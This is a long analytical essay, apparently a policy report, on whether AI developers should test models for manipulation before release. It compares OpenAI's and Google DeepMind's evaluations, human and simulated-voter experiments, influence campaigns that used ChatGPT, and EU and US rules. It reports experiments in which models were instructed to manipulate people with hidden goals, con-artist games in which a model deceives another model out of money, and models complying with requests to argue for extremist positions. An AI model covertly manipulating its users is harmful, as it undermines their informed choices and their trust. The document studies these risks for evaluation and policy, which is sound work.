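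An unfair election harms citizens however well the winner governs, because it takes away their power to choose their government. If someone secretly altered 15,000 ballots and changed the result, most people would call it a grave harm without waiting to see what happened to the economy. Measuring harm only in deaths and money leaves out this loss.

Persuasion differs from altering ballots because each voter still makes a choice. A definition that counted every election changed by AI as a catastrophe would include elections won by open, accurate campaigns with better arguments. Hidden or false influence is closer to altering ballots, because voters lack information they need to judge it. A framework that counted political harm would therefore have to consider the method of influence as well as the size of its effect.

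OpenAI requires that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, but people can correct an unfair result only if they know about it, and a small shift could easily go unnoticed. Tadepalli points out that polls in key midterm races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, even though Republicans had paid for most of the AI-generated advertising. This is reasonable evidence that those adverts did not have a large effect. But a shift of 0.3 points would be undetectable with a polling error of that size, even if it had decided the election.

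Other political harms might last much longer than one term of office. The false beliefs that Linch worries about could make people less able to manage the arrival of more powerful AI systems. The harm from these beliefs, or from entrenched preferences, is hard to measure in lives or dollars, and people whose preferences had changed might see nothing to correct.

Persuasion could also cause severe harm by OpenAI's own measure, most plausibly if a model persuaded a few well-placed people. For example, a maintainer persuaded to accept malicious code into widely used software could expose many companies to attack at once. OpenAI's existing work on social engineering covers some of this danger. The election calculation does not apply to such cases, because the damage depends on what the persuaded person controls rather than how many people a model can reach.

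## Whether manipulation can be measured before release

A test before release may show how strongly a model influences each person it talks to, but not how many people it will reach. The result is useful only if it helps predict behaviour outside the test and comes in time to affect a decision. OpenAI tested for this influence mainly with graded arguments and games between models, while Google DeepMind runs experiments with people.

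### OpenAI's tests up to 2025

OpenAI based its best-known persuasion test on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI's models wrote replies to real posts, and human graders rated them alongside replies from forum users. GPT-4o and deep research scored near the 80th percentile, meaning their replies were rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% of the time.

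The graders rated how persuasive a reply seemed, but the test did not measure whether it changed their minds. They saw only single replies, so the test also missed how persuasive a model could be when answering objections. The scoring did not distinguish honest, well-sourced replies from manipulative ones. The scale also fitted OpenAI's old thresholds badly, because a score near the top meant that a model argued better than most people on a forum, which is far from being a "country-wide change agent".

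OpenAI also had its models play two games with other models. In one, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from a second model, which has $100. In the other, it tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner guessing the plan. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got money in more than half of its con artist games and succeeded in about seven out of ten codeword games, higher rates than OpenAI's earlier models achieved. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4.5, it often succeeded as the con artist by asking for only two or three dollars.

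These games measure deception more directly than the forum test, and they put no volunteers at risk. But a model trained to be helpful may be unusually easy to deceive, and a trick that works on it may fail on a person. OpenAI was therefore right that its tests missed much of what matters in real persuasion. Google DeepMind's work provides the most evidence on whether a better test was possible.

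### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). All followed the same steps.

In the British finance study, for example, a participant believes she is trying out an investment platform. She divides an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund of large companies and a risky technology fund. She then discusses the choice, for at least five exchanges, with a chatbot that has secret instructions to favour one fund. Afterwards she divides the money again. She also decides whether to stake a real £1 bonus on her choice and whether to ask for a meeting with a financial adviser. Finally, the researchers explain the deception.

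The policy studies covered topics such as police use of facial recognition, and asked participants to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the health studies, participants chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements.

They randomly divided participants into three groups of about equal size:

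- One group talked to a model with instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or make up information.
- The control group read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

To measure efficacy, the researchers compared each model group with the people who read cards. They counted participants who began on the opposing side as having changed sides if their answers crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. The percentages below come from the study's published counts.

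| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

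The model clearly outperformed the cards in finance, and it changed opinions in policy. Its effect on behaviour was smaller, and the differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. In health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards at getting people to change sides.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was least effective in health. This is true relative to the cards it was compared with, but when told to manipulate, the model got a larger share of people to change sides in health than in policy. It looks weak in health partly because the health cards were so effective. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards. A developer using this design could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous by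 changing what it compares the model with.

### Why counting manipulative tactics did not predict the effect

The researchers measured propensity by having another AI model check every reply in the policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and blaming an outside group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the model given only a hidden goal.

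The first model produced more than three times the share of manipulative replies that the second did, but it changed about the same share of people's minds (49% against 46%, a difference that could be due to chance). A developer that had counted only manipulative tactics would have expected a much larger gap in changed minds, and it would have missed the difference in tactics by measuring changed minds alone.

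Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant. These are only correlations, because a model may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the failure.

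The count is also uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of borderline cases. People have trouble with such cases too. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a 2026 study of manipulative conversations, two trained raters gave identical manipulation scores to only 6 of 17 conversations, although their scores were usually closer than this suggests. A developer using this method can probably detect a large rise in blatant manipulation but could easily miss a small rise in subtle manipulation.

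### Results from one country may not apply in another

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Participants in India were more likely to sign, donate or pay in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more convinced of the position they already held.

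Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test manipulation wherever people will use the model. Their comparison only partly supports this, because it pools the different groups within each country. Some of the gap between countries may reflect how readily people there sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of who or what asks them. To show that the model itself is more manipulative in one country, the researchers would need to compare its advantage over the cards across countries.

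The study also leaves out the influence campaigns that OpenAI is mainly concerned about, but a different experiment could address those. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Uplift is the first result divided by the second. If volunteers could write 4 convincing campaign messages in an afternoon with a search engine and 20 with a model, the uplift would be 5. Researchers could ask volunteers to write for a harmless cause, but they would then have to show that the result also applies to harmful ones.

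### How Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company used a smaller experiment in its release decision. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read cards. The company compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

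Gemini 3 Pro and the older model both outperformed the cards on most measures, but Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between the two models. The results did not come near its alert threshold, so it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro did use manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind gave this finding less weight because its threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model.

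The report gives no figure for the alert threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far below it the model scored.

The finding of no significant difference is also weaker than it sounds. If about 210 people talked to each model, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,600 people per model. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should plan for this, because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. When researchers find no difference, they should also test whether their results rule out an effect large enough to worry about.

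Google DeepMind's choice of participants and tasks also matters. It measured willingness to donate and sign petitions, the behaviours Akbulut and colleagues later used for public policy. The results for finance and for India appeared in March 2026, four months after the safety report, so the release decision seems to have rested on results from one country and one kind of topic. The larger study showed that such results don't reliably predict those for other countries or topics.

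Even so, the experiment gave Google a result it could act on. It would probably have detected a large jump over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches the critical level needs further safeguards and a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google lists closer monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks among the possible safeguards. The test is better at finding a sudden change than at estimating the chance of severe harm, so it may not satisfy OpenAI's criterion that a test closely track the potential for such harm. It is still enough for some release decisions.

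### Simulated people as a cheaper substitute

An AI model can play the person being persuaded, which lets a developer run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested persuasion on both people and a model. The July 2025 edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports an experiment in which ten models tried to reverse the opinions of 8,913 people on subjects such as nuclear power and self-driving cars. The laboratory then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini in place of the human participants.

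The models moved people in the intended direction 51% of the time on average, and they moved the simulated voter that way 76% of the time. Even the 51% is generous, because a one-point shift on a ten-point scale counted as success and the laboratory reports no control group.

A developer could adjust the results if simulated voters were merely easier to persuade than people. The laboratory sees some promise in such an adjustment because the two sets of results follow a similar trend, but the correlation between the ten models' success rates with people and with the simulated voter is only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o ranked second with the simulated voter and ninth with people.

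Whether a model triggers a warning also depends largely on whether the voter is a person or a simulation. The laboratory's threshold for a warning, which it calls the yellow line, is a success rate of 60%. Only one of the ten models crossed it with people, but eight did with the simulated voter.

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested ten newer models only on simulated voters. The models succeeded in reversing opinions 82% to 99% of the time, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. In a second test, a task from OpenAI's public collection, the models tried to influence votes on ballot proposals. ByteDance's Doubao ranked last at reversing opinions but first at influencing votes, so a developer that ran only one test could have reached a different conclusion about the model depending on which test it chose.

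Other research helps explain the mismatch. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether six models could imitate 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments and reported any change of opinion. The models changed their minds more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. This failure is serious because a substitute for a persuasion test has to distinguish more persuasive messages from less persuasive ones.

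*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A model simulating a voter might therefore underestimate how persuasive another model is when it plays on people's feelings.

Simulation can also distort measurements of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of manipulative replies more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the model with only a hidden goal. The ranking of the two stayed the same.

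Automated tests work better when they only need to measure the model's behaviour. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any trick to get past its safeguards.

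This was the model Google DeepMind had cleared. The company's outside testers had also sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and threats to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful replies. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the prompts and the definitions of harm differed. But a developer could act on Kowal and colleagues' result by training the model to refuse, without knowing how many people the arguments would convince.

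### Experiments that deceive volunteers

A realistic manipulation test requires some deception, because people who know what a chatbot is trying to do will behave differently. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that real organisations would benefit from their donations, and stopped them from leaving the browser window to check. Participants agreed to take part, but their consent could not be fully informed because the researchers had hidden the experiment's purpose.

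An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of the deception, then had to pass a quiz on it. The researchers also limited the stakes. Participants could lose part of a small bonus, but nobody could take a supplement because the supplements were made up.

These limits make the test less informative about the cases that matter most. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more vulnerable. It would be hard to justify an experiment that tried to persuade volunteers to give up their religion or turn away from their families. For the reasons above, developers can't safely use simulated people instead.

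These limits are a reason to be modest about the results, but they don't show that testing is wrong. If a developer releases a model untested, any manipulation will affect people who never agreed to an experiment and will get no explanation afterwards. A test exposes a few hundred volunteers to a smaller risk, and they agree to take part and are told afterwards what was done. That justifies deceiving them only if the developer is prepared to use the results.

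### Fitting tests into release schedules

Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models now improve from week to week. A developer that ran a full study on every version would always be behind its newest model.

Staff time and any delay to the release cost far more than paying participants. Giving 610 people the £3 bonus that Akbulut and colleagues offered in the British policy study would cost £1,830. A developer can reduce staff time and delays by reusing the same design, recruiting participants in advance and running the study alongside its other safety tests. Google DeepMind completed its 610-person experiment in time for the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, so at least a modest study can fit the release schedule.

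Google also reserves its full assessment for new frontier models before their first release and for later versions whose abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether a later version needs one, it considers factors such as the model's size and scores on general tests, and it may run lighter versions of its safety tests.

This could miss a change in persuasiveness alone, such as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, because such a change might not look like a major gain in general ability. A short conversation test with a few hundred people could miss it too.

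Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past experiments to forecast a new model's effect on people. Researchers would work out how older models' scores on cheap automated tests relate to their effects in human studies, then apply that relationship to the new model's scores. They would run another human study when the forecast crossed a set limit, and occasionally as a check. The idea is sensible, but forecasting manipulation would require automated tests that respond to differences in training as well as in general ability. The weak match between simulated and human voters suggests that developers don't yet have such tests.

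### When a test is worth its cost

A test can be imperfect and still be worth running. A simple rule from decision theory, known as the value of information, shows when:

**chance that the result changes a decision × loss avoided if it does > cost of the test**

Under this rule, a result has no value unless it could change a decision, no matter how accurate it is. A rough result can be valuable if it sometimes prevents a large loss.

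Suppose a test costs $1 million, including staff time and a short delay. The chance that it changes the decision depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, the test to reveal this, and the developer to act on the result. The numbers below are invented to show how a sceptic and a supporter of testing might reason.

| | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerously manipulative | 2% | 10% |
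| Chance that the test reveals it | 25% | 70% |
| Chance that the developer then acts | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that the result changes the decision | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Loss avoided | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected benefit | $50,000 | $49 million |

In this example, the sceptic would skip the test and the supporter would run it because they disagree about the chance that it would change the decision. Their estimates of that chance differ by a factor of almost 100, while their estimates of the loss differ by a factor of 10. Even if the sceptic accepted the supporter's $1 billion loss, the expected benefit would be only $500,000, less than the test costs. The test would still be worthwhile to the supporter at the sceptic's $100 million loss, with an expected benefit of $4.9 million.

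A large enough loss could reverse this. A $1 million test that could prevent a $200 billion loss, which OpenAI would count as severe harm, would be worth running even if it had only a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing the decision. OpenAI's case therefore depends heavily on its judgment that persuasion falls short of severe harm.

The evidence on test quality mostly concerns the second row of the table. Experiments with people can probably reveal a large increase in a model's influence in conversation. They are much less likely to reveal a small increase, a danger to a particular group of users, or a model's usefulness for running a propaganda campaign. A supporter who gives each of these a 70% chance of detection is too optimistic, but the sceptic's 25% seems too low for a large increase in the kind of influence the test measures.

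The developer largely controls the third row. It can make a test more valuable by deciding in advance how it will respond to a bad result, which is the purpose of a threshold. If a company says a test isn't worth running because no result would change its plans, that reason depends on its own policy, which it could change.

The rule also has to account for false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, the supporter's developer acted on 70% of those alarms, and each resulting delay cost $20 million, false alarms would add about $1.3 million to the expected cost of each test. That is more than the test itself costs, but far below the supporter's expected benefit. With the sceptic's numbers, testing is already a poor investment, and false alarms would make it worse.

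Whether the test is worth its cost can also depend on whose losses count. The developer pays for the test, but voters, fraud victims and other members of the public would bear most of the harm. Suppose the developer accepted all the supporter's numbers but expected to bear only 1% of the $1 billion loss. Its own expected benefit would be $490,000, less than half the cost of the test, while the total expected benefit would still be $49 million.

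## Whether outside remedies work without the developer's tests

A test prevents less harm if another protection would have stopped the harm anyway. OpenAI has pointed to content labelling, misuse investigations and wider efforts by society. Most of these deal with material that people pass on to others, such as a fake recording or a planted article. They do much less about a chatbot that influences the person it is talking to, because normally only that person and the company running the chatbot see the conversation.

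### Labels and watermarks

When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, it named its work with C2PA and its support for two state bills as its contributions to a societal solution. Both concern provenance data, which the Florida House of Representatives' *Provenance of Digital Content* (2025) defines as covering the origin of digital content and later changes to it. C2PA's standard attaches this information to a file as metadata, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. A newspaper that receives a picture can check the signature and learn that an image generator made it. If the file has no metadata, the newspaper can't tell whether the picture is an ordinary photograph or someone removed the record, for instance by taking a screenshot.

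Neither bill became law. California's AB 3211 would have required AI providers to put hidden, "maximally indelible" watermarks in the content their systems create, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). The bill had failed more than seven months before OpenAI cited it. It went to the inactive file on 31 August 2024, according to CalMatters' *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). Florida's HB 369 would have required developers to offer provenance data and tools for reading it, and some social media platforms to preserve that data. It died in the Florida House in June 2025, according to the Florida Senate's *Provenance of Digital Content* (2025).

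California now has a similar law, the AI Transparency Act. Legislators delayed it from January to August 2026, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the law mainly requires generative AI services with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free tool for detecting AI-generated content. Only state authorities can enforce the law. Large platforms do not have to look for provenance data until January 2027, and the marking duties do not cover text.

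Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that machines can recognise it, although systems already on the market had until 2 December. In June, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the code asks for most content to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark that may survive if someone removes the metadata. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and may get more requests for information from regulators. The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

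The code is weakest on text. Words copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a single mark for them. Watermarks are also less reliable in text, especially in short passages. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

It is too early to judge either law by its results. Even a perfect label would show only where content came from, not whether it is true or fair. In a private conversation, a label would add almost nothing, since someone using ChatGPT already knows that an AI wrote the reply.

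### What OpenAI's investigators found in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is the best recent evidence on misuse investigations. It describes two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

In the first, operators in Russia appear to have secretly controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's ties with Latin America. Its local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but they also interfered in domestic politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI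 journalists, think tanks*). The government denied the claim.

The second campaign came from Iran and used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran war. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention.

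OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far a campaign spreads across platforms, into the mainstream media and into politics. Most of the campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave the lowest rating to a campaign of apparently Chinese origin that spread false claims about OpenAI itself. It rated the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5, the highest rating it had given to a campaign it disrupted.

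In one respect, this supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). No test of the model's persuasiveness would have predicted this campaign. But monitoring revealed influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI was struck by how closely the Russian and Iranian operations resembled those of the years before AI.

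But OpenAI would have had much less to find if the operators had written their reports without AI.

Both campaigns had also reached the public before OpenAI exposed them. The planted articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and the water recording was about five months old. OpenAI may have banned some of the accounts well before it published the report, so these dates do not show how quickly it acted.

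Labels would have done little against either campaign. People wrote much of the Social Research Center's published material. ChatGPT helped with scripts for the fake recordings, but a mark in a script disappears when someone reads the words aloud or puts them into another company's voice generator. The Iranian operators had ChatGPT improve their articles before sending them to editors. An outlet that reviewed such an article and took responsibility for it might not have had to label it, even under European law.

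### What these reports cannot show

A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but could not directly see what the other models produced from them.

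Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of investigations and presents the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". The number of published cases therefore doesn't reliably show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing.

The reports also measure how far a message spread, which is different from how many people it persuaded. Bolivia's denial shows that the government took the rumour seriously, but not how many people in La Paz believed it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, and researchers have seldom tried to answer it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information, and only nine claimed to measure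 an impact. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that AI-enabled operations had limited success in reaching real audiences, judging by engagement with their posts.

The Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it misses those that work by building relationships, joining communities or influencing people in individual conversations with AI. If a company's assistant quietly favoured one candidate in a million private chats, the scale would register no spread, because the assistant would have posted nothing on any platform.

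Exposing an operation does not always stop it. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told Lawfare that repeated exposure had apparently strengthened Doppelganger, a Russian campaign. But publicity can still help other people investigate. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation linked to a supposed expert institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute's website listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it.

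### Platforms, fact-checkers and public education

Social media platforms can see much that an AI developer cannot, such as who shares a post and which accounts act together. They can remove a network of fake accounts without knowing which model wrote the posts or how persuasive that model is.

The US government, however, has withdrawn from some of this work. Nextgov's *America's next information war* (2025) reported that federal agencies largely stopped coordinating with platforms on removing content around mid-2023, partly because of lawsuits that called the practice censorship. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the government was also cutting back its efforts to debunk influence campaigns and alert the public to them. Some of society's defences were therefore already weakening when OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that many of the solutions had to come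 from society.

Fact-checkers and officials responded to the Russian campaign in Latin America. In March 2026, for example, Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. But fact-checkers usually publish corrections after many people have seen the original claim, and they can't correct a misleading argument that a chatbot makes to one person unless that person shares it.

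People can in principle use what they learn from public education in private conversations, but the persuasion experiments give mixed evidence on how much this could help. People in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at sensing false information, so telling them to trust their suspicions would probably not have worked. But users rated Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot as more biased, perhaps because a slant is easier to notice than a false fact. Neither experiment tested whether teaching people what to look for would protect them.

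### What outsiders have been able to test

Critics of the omission argue that everyone else needs the developer's results to prepare. Outsiders have nevertheless measured a good deal for themselves.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the outside body best placed to test models for manipulation. It lists human influence among its main areas of risk research, and according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, it is one of the few independent bodies with direct access to some of the most powerful models before release. It also has the necessary expertise, since its randomised trials had involved almost 100,000 people by the time of Gausen's talk.

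Even so, AISI's largest published experiments used models that were already available. Its finding about the more persuasive version of GPT-4o came out months after that version was released, and AISI announced the study's publication in the journal *Science* only in December 2025. Millions of people could have used the model in the meantime. OpenAI could have run a similar comparison before releasing the update, if it had been willing to wait for the results.

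Outsiders can test models much faster when they don't need volunteers. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests every week whether models will help spread state propaganda. It collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and picks out 50 potentially harmful claims. It then asks 17 models, in four different wordings, to write social media posts promoting each claim. Another model judges the replies, and it agreed with human judges about 92% of the time on whether a model had complied.

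Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 omitted the harmful claim or made it less harmful 91% of the time, while Mistral's small Ministral 14B did so only 9% of the time. Mistral's smaller models often invented details that made the claim worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 44.5% of cases but never made a claim more harmful. With roughly a week of data on the newest models, the researchers could also see that Claude Opus 5 complied about 13% of the time, compared with 3% for its predecessor.

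This is a quick and useful warning about models' willingness to write such posts rather than their ability to persuade. Quelle and colleagues did not test whether the posts would convince anyone. Some models scored well partly because they avoided political posts, including harmless ones. The researchers also used the released versions, through a service that offers many companies' models, and did not give them web search or other tools, which a real operator might supply.

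Another study, *IO Factory* (2026), uses an artificial social network to follow entire influence campaigns, from secret coordination between accounts to the posts that simulated citizens see. This can show how a campaign's parts fit together, which no test of single messages can. The results depend on assumptions about how the simulated citizens react, and the researchers do not present them as estimates of real-world persuasion.

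Outsiders who study commercial chatbots usually lack early access, a version without refusals, and the company's records of how people use the product. Those records would show how often users ask about politics, or how a chatbot's memory of past conversations changes its arguments. Velez and colleagues had such records only for the chatbot they built themselves.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can remove its refusals and test it as thoroughly as they like. But by then, nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

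### Which remedies would benefit from the developer's results

The claim that outsiders need the developer's results is too broad, because several remedies work the same way however persuasive a model is.

| Remedy | Harm it can reach | Would a persuasion test before release improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and watermarks | Images, audio and video that people pass on; text only weakly | No |
| Misuse investigations | Campaigns that use the developer's own service | Somewhat, by showing how many investigators to assign and which uses to check first |
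| Platform enforcement | Fake accounts and coordinated posting | Little, because platforms can judge how accounts behave |
| Fact-checks and denials | False claims that become public | Little |
| Public education | Most kinds, in principle | Somewhat, by showing which tactics people fail to notice |
| Monitoring of ordinary conversations | A chatbot's influence on its own users | Yes |

For organised propaganda, then, OpenAI has a reasonable case, because platforms and fact-checkers could do most of their work without a persuasion score.

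The case for relying on outside remedies is much weaker for private conversations. Banning accounts works against a propagandist because the user is causing the harm. If a chatbot manipulates its own user, banning the account would punish the victim, and the developer would have to change the model or the product instead. Monitoring for the problem would also require scanning ordinary people's conversations about politics, money or health for signs of undue influence. A test with volunteers avoids that intrusion and can find the problem before the model has millions of users.

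Outsiders can do some of this testing after release. They can ask a public chatbot about an election thousands of times and see whether its answers lean one way. They would have more trouble finding influence that appears only after months of conversation with one person, or only with people who are lonely or in debt.

AISI could run the test instead of the developer. It already has the methods and some of the access, so a developer could give it a new model several weeks before release, together with a version that rarely refuses requests. The developer would still have to hold the release until the results arrived.

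## What the rules in Europe and the United States require

Where a developer offers a model determines whether the model must be tested for manipulation before release. Most leading developers have agreed to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, before they put a new model on the European Union market. California and New York have laws on catastrophic AI risks, but their definitions of those risks exclude most manipulation.

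### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can contest this. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce systemic risks.

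The EU AI Act does not list the risks that a provider must test for. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect on the European market, for instance by harming public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Whether manipulation meets this definition is open to dispute.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 settles whether companies that sign it may leave dangerous capabilities out of their evaluations. Independent experts wrote the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

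Under the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories consider a broad range of possible dangers and decide which are systemic risks for their model. They must also include four "specified" risks every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an online edition by one of the drafters, reproduces the definitions in Appendix 1.4. The appendix defines harmful manipulation as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The target must be either a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition particularly emphasises influence that builds over several turns of conversation and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It can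 therefore cover a chatbot's private conversations as well as organised propaganda.

OpenAI begins its own definition with nearly the same words, but does not mention private conversations or the targeting of a few powerful people.

### What the Code requires for each risk

Commitment 3 of the Code sets out five elements of analysis, which may overlap and which a developer may need to repeat. A signatory must carry out all five for manipulation:

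1. **Gather information that does not depend on the model.** A developer could review persuasion experiments, past influence campaigns and interviews with people who may be vulnerable.
2. **Evaluate the model.**
3. **Model the risk.** The developer works out how the model could lead to harm, starting from scenarios it has already written.
4. **Estimate the risk.** It judges how probable and how severe the harm would be. A rating such as "moderate" is enough.
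5. **Monitor the model after release.** It can collect complaints, watch social media for patterns of use, and support outside research.

Measure 3.2, which covers the second element, requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) "and/or" effects. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour. The developer can choose among many methods, including sets of questions, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people cause harm. The Code therefore doesn't require an experiment like Google DeepMind's, which had thousands of volunteers.

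The Code does set demanding standards for whichever method the developer chooses. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. The results must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The Code suggests that testers usually need at least 20 business days. The developer must also have qualified outsiders run their own evaluations.

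Measure 3.2 has no exception for a risk that is new or hard to measure. The Code gives some relief elsewhere:

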